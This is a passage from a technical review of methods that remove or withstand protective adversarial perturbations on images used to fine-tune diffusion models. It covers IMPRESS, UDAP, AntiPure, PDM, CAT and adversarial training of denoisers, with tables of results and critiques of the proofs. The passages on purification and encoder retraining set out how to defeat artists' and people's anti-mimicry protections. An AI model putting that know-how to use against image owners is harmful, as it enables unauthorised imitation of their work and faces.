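The results also depend on which diffusion model does the cleaning. Xue and Chen, who found that models working directly on pixels are hard to attack, used one such model, DeepFloyd IF, as a purifier. For the strong AdvDM perturbations mentioned above, it lowered the FID from 297 to 161, slightly below the figure for clean images. GrIDPure, which uses a weaker pixel model, reached 200. A purifier that worked on latent codes gave 300, no better than no cleaning, presumably because the perturbation disrupts its encoder in the same way as that of the model it is meant to protect.

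### Using the reconstruction error

IMPRESS, a method by Cao and colleagues, uses the encoder's weakness to detect perturbations. A clean picture looks much the same after Stable Diffusion encodes and decodes it, but a protected picture comes out visibly different because the perturbation has moved its latent code towards something else. For example, a Monet protected with Glaze comes out looking more like the Cubist style that Glaze used as its target.

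IMPRESS therefore searches for a picture $x'$ that survives this round trip and still looks like the perturbed picture $x_p$:

$$\min_{x'}\ \lVert x'-\mathcal D(\mathcal E(x'))\rVert^2+\alpha\,\max\big(\mathrm{LPIPS}(x',x_p)-\Delta,\ 0\big)$$

$\mathcal D$ is the decoder, $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms, and LPIPS measures how different two images look to people. The second term is zero unless that difference exceeds $\Delta$.

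IMPRESS raised the rate of successful imitation on the glazed paintings from 42.9% to 82.3%, compared with 68% for resizing. It helped less with photographs protected by PhotoGuard, where it raised the structural similarity between their edits and edits of the clean photographs from 0.41 to 0.49. Plain JPEG compression raised it to 0.52.

Cao and colleagues also tried to make Glaze resistant to their method by adding the round-trip error to Glaze's loss. With the best weight they found for this term, imitation still succeeded in 84.0% of cases after cleaning. They suspect that the two aims conflict, because Glaze works by making the encoder represent the picture wrongly, so the decoded picture differs from the one that went in.

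The search leaves out the denoiser to save computation. A perturbation that fools the denoiser but hardly disturbs the autoencoder could therefore get through.

### UDAP, step by step

*Universal Adversarial Purification with DDIM Metric Loss for Stable Diffusion* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) includes the denoiser in the round trip. Its method, UDAP, uses DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models), which generates pictures without adding fresh noise between steps. Because each step is deterministic, a program can also run the steps approximately backwards, from a picture to the noise that would produce it. This is called inversion.

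1. The encoder turns the input image $x$ into a latent code $z$.
2. Inversion, written $q$, takes the code part of the way towards noise. In the experiments it covers 10 steps of a 20-step schedule, with an empty prompt.
3. The denoiser takes the same steps in the normal direction, written $p$, and the decoder turns the result into a reconstructed image.
4. The program measures the error between this image and the input:

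$$L_{\text{DDIM}}(z)=\lVert\,\mathcal D(p(q(z)))-x\,\rVert^2$$

5. If the error is above a threshold, the program adjusts $z$ to reduce it and goes back to inversion.
6. Once the error reaches the threshold, or after 100 rounds, the decoder turns $z$ itself into the cleaned image.

The threshold is 0.004, the average error for 1,000 clean ImageNet photographs. In an example with face images, the clean images also averaged 0.004. Images perturbed with Anti-DreamBooth, which targets the denoiser, averaged 0.034, and those perturbed with PID, which targets the encoder, averaged 0.669. Images perturbed with Mist, which targets both, averaged 0.056.

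It isn't obvious why reducing this error should clean the image. IMPRESS compares a candidate picture with its own reconstruction, but UDAP compares the reconstruction with the perturbed input, so a code with no error would reproduce the perturbation too. Presumably the round trip reproduces ordinary content much more easily than a perturbation, and the threshold allows enough error for the perturbation to be left out. If the error is a mean square on a scale from 0 to 1, a threshold of 0.004 corresponds to every colour value being wrong by 16 levels, which is enough to leave out most perturbations. This can't be the whole explanation, however, because stricter thresholds cleaned the images at least as well.

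### Does the proof behind UDAP hold?

Zheng and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the large errors. Their Proposition 1 states that a perturbed image $x_{\text{adv}}$ and its reconstruction $\hat x_{\text{adv}}$ differ by at least a clearly visible amount $Q$ when inversion runs almost all the way to noise:

$$\lVert x_{\text{adv}}-\hat x_{\text{adv}}\rVert\ge Q$$

The proof assumes, as part of the definition of a successful attack, that the denoiser's noise predictions for the clean image and its perturbed copy differ by at least $Q$. Near the end of inversion, an image consists almost entirely of predicted noise, so the inverted versions of the two images must also differ by about $Q$.

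Next, the proof assumes that some natural image $x'$ inverts to the same noise as the perturbed image. Running that noise forward again then gives $x'$. Finally, it assumes that inversion multiplies distances by at most a factor $L_t$:

$$\lVert q(x)-q(x')\rVert\le L_t\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

The left side is at least $Q$, so the clean image $x$ and the reconstruction $x'$ are at least $Q/L_t$ apart. The perturbed image is very close to $x$, so its reconstruction error is about as large. The proof assumes, based on earlier work, that $L_t$ is far below 1, which would make the error far larger than $Q$.

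These assumptions don't fit together. The proof treats inversion and denoising as exact inverses, but then the perturbed image would come back unchanged and the error would be zero. The argument works only if the round trip succeeds for natural images and fails for perturbed ones, which is what the proof is meant to show. The factor $L_t$ causes another conflict. If inversion shrinks distances, it should also bring the clean image and its perturbed copy closer together, yet an earlier step puts them $Q$ apart. Restricting the factor to pairs of natural images would avoid this, but the proof doesn't justify this restriction. The proposition also concerns inversion almost to pure noise, while UDAP stops halfway.

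UDAP therefore rests on the measured errors. These are encouraging because even the smallest gap, for Anti-DreamBooth, exceeds a factor of eight. But they are averages for three attacks, and a new attack could produce a smaller gap.

### What UDAP recovers

The main experiment used four photographs each of 100 people from two face datasets, CelebA-HQ and VGGFace2. Zheng and colleagues perturbed the photographs, cleaned them, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on each person with DreamBooth and generated 80 pictures from each model. The table gives the results for CelebA-HQ. The first number is an identity score, which is higher when the generated face looks more like the real person. The number in brackets is the share of pictures in which a detector found no face.

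| Attack | No cleaning | DiffPure | GrIDPure | UDAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 0.02 (87%) | 0.42 (24%) | 0.48 (21%) | 0.57 (14%) |
| Mist | 0.51 (12%) | 0.56 (10%) | 0.58 (11%) | 0.61 (11%) |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.40 (55%) | 0.58 (14%) | 0.58 (11%) | 0.62 (9%) |
| Anti-Diffusion | 0.25 (59%) | 0.33 (46%) | 0.46 (33%) | 0.51 (22%) |
| MetaCloak | 0.03 (73%) | 0.31 (54%) | 0.35 (48%) | 0.53 (24%) |

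Unperturbed photographs that had not been cleaned scored 0.63 (9%). Against Anti-DreamBooth, UDAP came very close to this score, but the two older methods were not far behind. UDAP's advantage was largest against MetaCloak, whose perturbations are optimised to survive random changes to the image. Even there, about a quarter of the pictures contained no detectable face, and the FID was 265, compared with 142 for unperturbed photographs. Zheng and colleagues ran DiffPure and GrIDPure with their default settings, so tuning them might narrow the gap.

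UDAP is fast enough for small collections. Eight GPUs cleaned 400 pictures in about 20 minutes, or 3 seconds per picture. When all the photographs were unperturbed, UDAP did little harm, lowering the identity score from 0.63 to 0.62 and raising the FID from 142.4 to 144.5. It also worked when the attack and the cleaning used different versions of Stable Diffusion (1.4 and 2.1).

The threshold at which UDAP stops is more worrying. Zheng and colleagues varied it in a test with 50 people, after perturbing two of each person's four photographs with Anti-DreamBooth.

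| Threshold | Identity score | FID | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.66 | 146.7 | 18 |
| 0.003 | 0.66 | 144.8 | 7 |
| 0.004 | 0.63 | 145.7 | 3 |
| 0.005 | 0.28 | 232.9 | 2 |

Raising the threshold from 0.004 to 0.005 cut the identity score by more than half, to 0.28. That is lower than the 0.40 that Anti-DreamBooth produced in the main experiment, where every photograph was perturbed and none were cleaned. Running 50 rounds on every picture gave an even lower score, 0.22, while 100 rounds gave 0.68. Incomplete cleaning may therefore do damage of its own. The default setting is close to this drop, and it comes from ImageNet photographs, which differ from portraits or paintings. A threshold of 0.003 is probably safer, though cleaning would take longer.

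Zheng and colleagues overstate UDAP's novelty when they describe it as, to their knowledge, the first universal purification method designed specifically for Stable Diffusion. Zhao and colleagues built GrIDPure in 2023 so that Stable Diffusion could learn from protected images, and Xue and Chen called their pixel-based method a "universal purifier" in 2024. IMPRESS is even more similar to UDAP because it also adjusts an image until a latent diffusion model can reconstruct it, but Zheng and colleagues neither cite it nor compare UDAP with it. UDAP adds the denoiser to this reconstruction and introduces a rule for when to stop adjusting the image.

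They also report no test against an attacker who knew about UDAP. Anti-Diffusion and MetaCloak aim to survive cleaning in general, but their designers didn't optimise them against UDAP. An attacker who knew about it might look for perturbations that keep the reconstruction error below 0.004, so that UDAP stops before changing anything. UDAP's deterministic steps may be another weakness, since DiffPure did much worse without randomness in the tests on classifiers.

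### Perturbations built to survive cleaning

Owners of images have responded by designing perturbations to survive purification. The obvious approach is to include the purifier in the optimisation. Zhao and colleagues tried this with DiffPure and AdvDM, and it failed. Yang, Cao and colleagues offer an explanation in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025). They cleaned a picture and its perturbed copy 100 times each and found that the random differences between runs were much larger than the difference between the two inputs. This variation makes it hard for an owner to aim for a precise pattern in the output.

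Their method, AntiPure, attacks the purifier instead. It looks for a perturbation that makes cleaning change the picture as much as possible:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \lVert\,\mathrm{Pure}(x+\delta)-(x+\delta)\,\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\eta$$

Computing this directly takes too much memory, so AntiPure raises the purifier's denoising loss and adds two terms. The first strengthens fine detail in small patches of the cleaned picture, which leaves a faint grid. The second makes the denoiser's predictions for different noise levels more alike, so the denoiser removes the wrong amount of noise.

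Attacking the purifier is harder than attacking Stable Diffusion. The purifier works on pixels, so it has no vulnerable encoder, and it doesn't train on the perturbed pictures. It also performs only the last few denoising steps, which determine texture but not layout. Yang and colleagues therefore hope only to leave enough visible damage for people to recognise a fake, and don't expect to destroy the face.

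The experiment used 50 people from each of the same two face collections and a perturbation budget of 8/255. GrIDPure cleaned the pictures 40 times, and DreamBooth then trained on them. On VGGFace2, AntiPure lowered the identity score to 0.548, while the four older perturbations left it between 0.592 and 0.605. On CelebA-HQ, the score was 0.611 with AntiPure and 0.642 with the best of the others. The differences are modest, and at least 90% of the pictures still contained a detectable face.

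Another test on CelebA-HQ varied the number of cleaning passes. Without perturbation or cleaning, the identity score was 0.694 and the FID was 37.4.

| Cleaning passes | Anti-DreamBooth, identity | AntiPure, identity | Anti-DreamBooth, FID | AntiPure, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.602 | 0.636 | 124.6 | 54.5 |
| 20 | 0.635 | 0.627 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| 30 | 0.647 | 0.608 | 81.2 | 68.8 |
| 40 | 0.639 | 0.599 | 77.3 | 78.2 |

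More cleaning mostly weakened Anti-DreamBooth but strengthened AntiPure, so a user who doesn't know which perturbation a picture contains can't tell whether cleaning it longer will help. However, the comparison didn't include unperturbed photographs put through the same GrIDPure passes, so some of the damage credited to AntiPure may come from GrIDPure itself.

AntiPure also assumes the owner has a copy of the purifier. Yang and colleagues leave making it work better against unknown purifiers to future work. Neither they nor Zheng and colleagues tested AntiPure against UDAP. UDAP uses Stable Diffusion's encoder and denoiser, so a perturbation made for a pixel-based purifier may not affect it.

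Other designs withstand particular kinds of cleaning. *Latent Diffusion Unlearning* (2025) reports that its perturbations kept personalisation from working unless DiffPure used more than 150 noise steps, which also changes the picture a good deal. Park, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*, trained a diffusion model to generate the perturbations. During training, they scored each perturbation after random compression, resizing or noise, so the model learned to produce patterns that survive these changes. The trained model generates a perturbation for a new picture in about one second.

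They tested their model, PDM, by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on pictures of ten people, with a perturbation budget of 12/255. The table gives the identity score multiplied by the share of pictures with a detectable face, so a lower number means stronger protection.

| Cleaning | No perturbation | PhotoGuard | Anti-DreamBooth | MetaCloak | PDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.406 | 0.172 | 0.308 | 0.321 | 0.070 |
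| JPEG | 0.420 | 0.408 | 0.399 | 0.338 | 0.123 |
| Blur | 0.400 | 0.416 | 0.379 | 0.323 | 0.165 |
| WebP compression | 0.437 | 0.453 | 0.420 | 0.404 | 0.221 |
| Noisy upscaling | 0.408 | 0.413 | 0.409 | 0.413 | 0.411 |
| FLUX | 0.389 | 0.410 | 0.430 | 0.376 | 0.373 |

JPEG compression removed nearly all of PhotoGuard's protection but left most of PDM's intact. PDM also held up well against blur and WebP compression, neither of which was used in its training. JPEG and blur therefore no longer reliably counter the newest perturbations, at least when the attack and the fine-tuning use the same version of Stable Diffusion.

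The last two rows differ because their methods use a large generative model to redraw the picture. After noisy upscaling, PDM's score was the same as with no perturbation.

Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, reached a similar result by telling ordinary image-editing models in plain words to remove noise. This worked across eight case studies covering six kinds of protection, without being adjusted for each scheme. It also outperformed specialised removal methods in the four cases where they were compared. Larger and newer models removed more of the protection. Most of these models work on latent codes, like the purifier that failed in Xue and Chen's test, but newer models have different autoencoders, which may explain why perturbations made for older ones no longer work on them.

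Pleimling and colleagues included their cleaning model in the optimisation of two protection schemes, but it still removed the resulting perturbations. They suggest hiding the signal in coarse patterns instead of fine detail. VINE, a watermark that works this way, looked promising against their method, but trimming 0.7% of the picture destroyed the watermark. Park and colleagues instead suggest including redrawing models in PDM's training. This would add computation to training but not to each new picture, though they leave open whether the protection would survive.

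## Can the model be trained to withstand perturbations?

Users have to clean every picture separately, whereas a model that tolerated perturbations would need extra computation only during training. Image classifiers are usually made tolerant through adversarial training. LEAF used this method for the text encoder, where the correct output was the one for the original prompt, but for the denoiser the correct output depends on the perturbation.

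### The right answer moves with the input

Here are the two training objectives, first for a classifier $f_\theta$ with loss $\ell$ and correct label $y$, then for a denoiser:

$$\text{Classifier:}\quad \min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\eta}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

$$\text{Denoiser:}\quad \min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\epsilon,t}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\eta}\ \Big\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t+\delta,\,t)-\Big(\epsilon+\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\Big)\Big\rVert^2\Big]$$

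A slightly altered photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat, so $y$ stays the same whatever $\delta$ is. The denoiser's target contains $\delta$ because of the way diffusion training makes noisy images. Adding $\delta$ to a noisy image gives

$$x_t+\delta=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\Big(\epsilon+\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\Big)$$

The perturbed input is the same clean image $x_0$ with different noise, so the denoiser should predict the new noise. If it still predicted the original noise $\epsilon$, subtracting that prediction would leave the perturbation in the image. Dividing by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ to recover the clean image would then amplify the perturbation, by a factor of about 3.6 at step 500.

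Briglia, Mirza and colleagues (2025) say in *What is Adversarial Training for Diffusion Models?* that a classifier needs invariance but a denoiser needs equivariance, meaning that its output must change along with its input. For the 2026 version, *Why Adversarially Train Diffusion Models?*, they trained a diffusion model for invariance on CIFAR-10 by penalizing any difference between its predictions for $x_t$ and $x_t+\delta$. Its images had an FID of 356.9, compared with 7.2 for ordinary training.

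A mild version of the same mistake can be harmless. ADM-IP, an earlier method, adds small random perturbations during training and keeps $\epsilon$ as the target. In tests described below, it improved image quality with some samplers (procedures for running the denoising steps) and reduced it with others.

### Training against the model's own errors

Even without an attacker, a denoiser has to handle inputs that differ from its training data. It is trained on noisy versions of real photographs, but during generation its input comes from its own previous step and contains that step's errors, which can build up.

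Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Diffusion-Based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness*, use adversarial training to reduce this problem. They assume that the noisy images the model produces have a distribution close to the real one, so training should minimise the worst loss over all distributions within some distance of it. They prove that this is equivalent to ordinary noise prediction with a particular shift $\delta_t$ added to each noisy image. This shift is not known in advance, but they show that it is probably small, so they train against the worst shift of limited size. This gives the denoiser objective above, which is a cautious substitute because the worst shift may never occur during generation.

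Standard adversarial training is slow because it takes several steps to find each perturbation before it updates the model once. Wang and colleagues update both the perturbation and the model's weights at every step. Their method needs about as much computation as ordinary training with the same number of updates, and it ran 2.6 times as fast as standard adversarial training.

They fine-tuned existing models on CIFAR-10 at 32 by 32 pixels and ImageNet at 64 by 64. On ImageNet with the DDIM sampler and five denoising steps, FID fell from 60.1 to 43.0. The same amount of additional standard training left it at 60.3, so the improvement didn't come from longer training. With 50 steps, where errors are smaller, FID fell from 5.65 to 4.67, but ADM-IP raised it to 6.94.

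They also tried the method on a full text-to-image model, a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that generates 512 by 512 pixel pictures in a few steps. With eight steps, adversarial training lowered the FID from 12.62 to 10.68 and left the CLIP score almost unchanged, so it doesn't have to make clean pictures worse. Despite the paper's title, these experiments measure the quality of ordinary generation with no attacker, so they don't show whether the trained model would resist attacks such as AdvDM.

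### Training the denoiser to respond smoothly

Briglia and colleagues do test their models under attack. They also want models to learn from noisy images without reproducing the noise. Their method treats a perturbation as a change to the noise, so the perturbed input is

$$x_t^{\delta}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,(\epsilon+\delta)$$

and the training loss is

$$L=\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\epsilon\rVert^2+\lambda_t\,\big\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_t^{\delta},t)-\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)+\delta\big]\big\rVert^2$$

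The first term is the ordinary loss. The second compares the model's predictions for two neighbouring inputs and penalises any difference other than $\delta$ itself. The weight $\lambda_t$ sets the strength of this penalty. To choose $\delta$, the program starts from a random perturbation and takes one step in the direction that changes the prediction most. Training takes about 2.5 times as long as usual, but generation takes no longer.

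The experiments used small models without text prompts. In some runs, Briglia and colleagues added random noise to 90% of the training images. The stronger noise had a standard deviation of 0.2, or 40% of the natural variation in CIFAR-10 images. The table gives the FID of the generated pictures, always measured against clean images.

| Dataset (pixels) | Training method | Clean training images | Weak noise | Strong noise |
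|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (32 × 32) | ordinary | 7.2 | 58.1 | 102.7 |
| CIFAR-10 (32 × 32) | adversarial | 28.7 | 24.7 | 24.8 |
| CelebA faces (64 × 64) | ordinary | 3.5 | 54.9 | 96.0 |
| CelebA faces (64 × 64) | adversarial | 19.8 | 14.5 | 16.5 |
| LSUN bedrooms (256 × 256) | ordinary | 9.9 | 53.8 | 95.9 |
| LSUN bedrooms (256 × 256) | adversarial | 57.1 | 44.1 | 44.3 |

Adversarial training helped a lot when the training images were noisy. When they were clean, FID was four to six times as high as with ordinary training, though Briglia and colleagues describe the increase as slight. A developer with a clean dataset would lose a lot of image quality in exchange for this robustness.

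Briglia and colleagues also tried random perturbations, which take less computation because they need no search. On CIFAR-10 these gave an FID of 79.2 with weak noise and 68.0 with strong noise. They say that even this version is far better than the baselines, but with weak noise it did worse than ordinary training. The search for harmful perturbations seems to provide most of the benefit.

Their attack perturbs the partly denoised image at some or all of the 1,000 denoising steps. Its strongest form averages over several draws of random noise to find a reliable direction for the perturbation. When the attack perturbed a quarter of the steps, the FID was 57.6 for the ordinary model and 25.9 for the adversarially trained one. When it perturbed every step, both models failed, with FIDs of 248.6 and 132.6.

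Only someone who controls the generation process can carry out this attack. Briglia and colleagues present it as a tool for analysis and don't claim it is practical. A person who uploads a perturbed photograph changes the input once, before the first step, and can't alter the intermediate images.

Training may come to need less computation. In an early test on noisy CelebA images, the researchers trained a model normally and applied the new loss only in the last 100 passes through the data. With weak noise, the FID was 23.3, worse than the 14.5 from using the loss throughout but much better than the 65.4 from ordinary training. The paper leaves larger, newer models to future work.

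### Why smoothing removes detail

A little algebra shows where the detail goes. At any step, the model's current estimate of the clean picture is

$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-n_t}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

where $n_t=\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$ is the predicted noise, scaled to the strength it has in the noisy image.

When the second term in Briglia and colleagues' loss is zero, replacing $x_t$ by $x_t^{\delta}$ adds $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\delta$ to both the input and the noise that the formula subtracts from it. The two additions cancel, so equivariance in the predicted noise makes the estimated image $\hat x_0$ invariant to the perturbation.

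An estimate that changes little with the input is useful against a perturbation, but a good estimate should sometimes change. Suppose a small patch in the training pictures is always either black or white, and the noisy input leaves both possible. A slightly darker input should tip the estimate towards black, and a slightly lighter one towards white. The smoothing term penalises this response, and the easiest way to reduce the penalty is to estimate a grey in between, which blurs the detail. If the estimate never responded to the input, every starting noise would lead to the same picture.

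The pictures fit this explanation. Adversarially trained models produced pictures with smoother surfaces and less background clutter, although the main objects remained recognisable. Briglia and colleagues report less variation among the pictures, but no loss of whole categories. The loss of detail also has a benefit, since fewer of the pictures were near-copies of training images. The overall weight on the smoothing term is 0.3 by default. At 0.5 the pictures became too smooth, while lower values left more noise.

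One likely reason Wang and colleagues' training improved clean pictures is that its perturbations are small. On CIFAR-10, their settings allow a change with a length of at most 2.5, while random noise for an image of that size has a length of about 55. At the noisiest steps, Briglia and colleagues allow each value to move by about one standard deviation of the noise, so the change can be more than half as long as the noise. Wang and colleagues also compare each prediction with the true noise, whereas Briglia and colleagues' second term compares it with another prediction.

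### A perturbed photograph is a different problem

These methods perturb the noisy image, while an attacker perturbs the photograph before any noise is added. In a latent diffusion model, the encoder then turns the attacker's change into a shift $\delta_z$ in the latent code, which can be several times as large. The denoiser receives

$$\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,(z_0+\delta_z)+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

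where $z_0$ is the latent code of the clean photograph.

There are two reasonable training targets for this input. Treating $\delta_z$ as part of the picture makes the target $\epsilon$. The denoiser then learns the shifted code accurately, but the decoder may turn that code into a spoiled picture. Treating $\delta_z$ as noise makes the target $\epsilon+\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\delta_z/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$, which leads back to the clean code. Training on this second target requires a clean copy of each picture.

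*ADBM* (2024) fine-tunes a diffusion model on adversarially perturbed images so that its denoising steps lead to the clean versions. The resulting model purifies images for another system to use, so its success is only weak evidence that a text-to-image model could learn to do the same and still generate good images.

A more direct defence would repeatedly search for harmful perturbations with AdvDM, the attack by Liang and colleagues, and train the model to lower its training loss on the perturbed images. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Briglia and colleagues tested this in their experiments. It would also take a lot of computation for a model the size of Stable Diffusion, because each search requires gradients through both the denoiser and the encoder.

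### Retraining the image autoencoder

Correcting the encoder may be easier. *CAT* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the latent codes of clean face photographs with those of perturbed copies, using nine kinds of protective perturbation. All nine moved the codes further than random noise with the same budget did.

Peng and colleagues then tested whether the denoiser has trouble learning from these distorted codes. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on a single photograph until it could reproduce that photograph from its prompt. The model reproduced the distorted codes about as accurately as clean ones. They conclude that perturbations harm the model mainly by giving the denoiser the wrong code, which it then learns well. One photograph is limited evidence, but the result fits the finding that models without an encoder are hard to attack.

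Their method, CAT (contrastive adversarial training), adds small trainable layers called adapters to the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1. The original weights stay fixed. Training minimises the reconstruction error on perturbed pictures $x_a$:

$$L_{\text{CAT}}=\mathbb{E}_{x_a}\left[\lVert\mathcal D(\mathcal E(x_a))-x_a\rVert^2\right]$$

CAT uses the perturbed picture itself as the target, so it doesn't need a clean copy. This works because the perturbation is faint enough that a picture reproduced with it intact still looks normal, rather than like a chaotic pattern.

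The main experiment used photographs of five people from each of two face datasets, with a perturbation budget of 16/255 for tools whose budget could be adjusted. After training the adapters, Peng and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the perturbed photographs with DreamBooth. The table gives some of the results for CelebA-HQ. The scores combine likeness and face detection as the PDM scores do, but here a higher score means better recovery.

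| Perturbation | No adapters | Adapters in both parts | Encoder only | Decoder only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 0.340 | 0.643 | 0.529 | 0.344 |
| Mist | 0.160 | 0.572 | 0.501 | 0.152 |
| Glaze | 0.363 | 0.610 | 0.577 | 0.398 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.471 | 0.662 | 0.597 | 0.489 |
| MetaCloak | 0.497 | 0.642 | 0.578 | 0.507 |

Adapters in the decoder alone made little difference, which supports the idea that the encoder is the main problem. Adapters in both the encoder and decoder gave the best likeness, although adapters in the encoder alone often gave better image quality. The gains varied more when Peng and colleagues fine-tuned the model with LoRA. For one variant of a perturbation called SDS, the score on CelebA-HQ rose only from 0.464 to 0.497.

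The method requires little training or storage. Training takes 1,000 steps, half as many as the DreamBooth fine-tuning that follows, and the adapters take up 104 megabytes. Much smaller adapters may be enough. In a test with AdvDM on the other dataset, the score was 0.350 without adapters, 0.544 with the full-sized ones and 0.525 with adapters of 1/32 the rank, which determines their size.

CAT trains on pictures that somebody has already perturbed, without the inner search for the most harmful perturbation that the "adversarial training" in its name suggests. An attacker with a copy of the adapted encoder could compute a new perturbation against it, which the experiments don't test. Peng and colleagues developed CAT to show that protective perturbations are fragile, so it only has to defeat existing ones.

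The adapters' effect on clean images is also unclear. Peng and colleagues use adapters partly because retraining the whole autoencoder might make it worse at handling clean images, but they report no results for clean images with the adapters in place. Their comparison also lacks a score for models fine-tuned on clean photographs, so it doesn't show how much damage remains.

An experiment from October 2026 suggests that an encoder can learn to handle perturbations in pictures it has never seen. In *Beyond User-Side Defenses*, Kang, Park and Ahn (2026) first made the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1 more sensitive to Mist, to make protected images harder to edit. They then tested how easily this added sensitivity could be undone by retraining the encoder to reconstruct the clean version of each perturbed picture. They retrained it on 73 paintings by Monet and tested it on 100 other artworks.

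The difference in appearance between an edit of a perturbed picture and the same edit of the clean one was 0.225 with the original Stable Diffusion, 0.751 with the more sensitive version and 0.118 after 20 passes of retraining. The retrained encoder was therefore less affected by Mist than the original one, although the goal was only to remove the added sensitivity.

This result is encouraging for anyone who wants a robust encoder, but the test used only one perturbation tool, in both training and testing, with a small budget of 2/255. An encoder could also score well on this measure by blurring every picture, since that would make the two edits look alike. A stronger test would compute new perturbations against the retrained encoder and check how well it reconstructs clean pictures.

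### Random corruption and deliberate perturbation

Large training sets contain many accidental errors, such as wrong captions and unrelated pictures. Methods that cope with these errors may not cope with perturbations, because random errors push training in many directions and partly cancel out over a large dataset, whereas an optimised perturbation pushes it in a direction chosen to do harm.

One way to handle bad training data is to give it less influence. The ordinary loss squares each error, so a few very large errors can dominate training. Khrapov, Popov and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Diffusion Models's Data-Corruption Resistance using Scheduled Pseudo-Huber Loss*, replace the square of each error $e$ with

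$$H_\rho(e)=\rho^2\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{e^2}{\rho^2}}-1\right)$$

For errors much smaller than $\rho$, this is close to the ordinary loss, $e^2/2$. For much larger errors, it grows only in proportion to $e$. With $\rho=0.1$, an error of 1 produces a gradient about a tenth as large as it would with $e^2/2$. $\rho$ also varies by step. It is small at the noisiest steps, where outliers do the most harm, and larger near the end of generation, where fine detail forms.

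Khrapov and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on seven small sets of pictures after replacing 15%, 30% or 45% of each set with unrelated images. They measured how much this lowered the similarity between generated pictures and the clean ones. With 45% replaced, the drop was smaller with the new loss than with the ordinary one for five of the seven sets. For a landscape style, it was 0.06 instead of 0.38. For the other two sets, the drop was almost zero with the ordinary loss (0.01 and 0.00) but 0.13 and 0.22 with the new one. Using the new loss as a precaution adds almost no computation, but it can therefore do harm.

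The method can identify outliers only if most of the images are clean. Khrapov and colleagues expect it to fail if somebody has perturbed the whole dataset, as in a typical personalisation case where every picture comes from one artist who has protected all of them. They didn't test the method on deliberate poisoning.

Other methods learn from noisy images by using information about which images are noisy and by how much. Someone who downloads perturbed pictures usually doesn't have this information. Briglia and colleagues tested one of these methods, by Daras and colleagues, on CIFAR-10 without reliable information about which images were noisy. With weak noise in 90% of the images, the Daras method had an FID of 94.5 or 102.7, depending on the setup, compared with 24.7 for the Briglia method. On clean images the Daras method did better, at 14.0 or 14.9 against 28.7.

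A small amount of random corruption can even help. Chen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models*, trained more than 50 models on datasets with some labels or captions changed at random and the pictures left unchanged. With up to 7.5% of these labels or captions wrong, the models generated better and more varied pictures than models trained on clean data. Nearly all the measures eventually got worse as the errors increased. The result held for several kinds of diffusion model, including a fast version of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

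Chen and colleagues suggest that errors in captions keep a model from reproducing its training data too closely. They prove, in a simplified mathematical setting, that random noise in the vector for a class increases the variety of the model's outputs. They therefore propose adding a little noise to the prompt's vectors during training, which improved their models without any wrong captions. This noise increases variety, whereas Briglia and colleagues' smoothing reduces it, probably because the noise loosens the link between prompt and picture without restricting how the denoiser responds to the noisy image.

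Chen and colleagues' results don't show that slight poisoning is harmless, because the errors they studied were mostly random and none was optimised to damage the model. They report benefits to quality and variety, so it is also unclear whether noise in the prompt's vectors makes a model better at handling misspelt prompts. The LEAF experiments give some reason for hope, since training on random edits helped there too.

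### What would a guarantee look like?

Tests show only that a model withstands the attacks someone has tried. A certified guarantee is a proof that no perturbation within a given size limit can change the output by more than a stated amount. For classifiers, randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter described in 2019, can provide such proofs. It classifies many copies of an input, each with different random noise added, and takes the majority vote. If one label wins by a wide margin, a small change to the input can't change the result.

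Randomised smoothing is hard to transfer to image generation because images can't be combined by a vote, and averaging many different pictures of a dog produces a blur. Briglia and colleagues compare the random version of their method to randomised smoothing, but it only uses random perturbations for training. It has no vote and doesn't provide a certified budget.

Another approach is to limit how much each part of the model can enlarge a difference between two inputs. Suppose the encoder enlarges it by at most a factor $A$ and each of $n$ denoising steps by at most a factor $K$. If the random noise is the same in both runs, the final latent codes differ by at most

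$$A\,K^{n}\,\lVert\delta\rVert$$

For 50 steps, $K^n$ is about 11 if $K=1.05$ but about 9,100 if $K=1.2$, which is too large to be useful. Forcing $K$ to 1 at every step would give a strong guarantee but limit what the model can draw, because a generator that draws both cats and dogs has to turn some nearly identical noise patterns into clearly different pictures.

Wang and colleagues instead prove that if the worst-case loss at every step and the mismatch at the start are below some limit, the distribution of generated pictures differs from the real one by no more than that limit. This guarantee covers errors that build up during generation, but it doesn't protect any particular photograph from an attacker. The condition is also hard to check, because a search for harmful perturbations can miss the worst one and so underestimate the worst-case loss.

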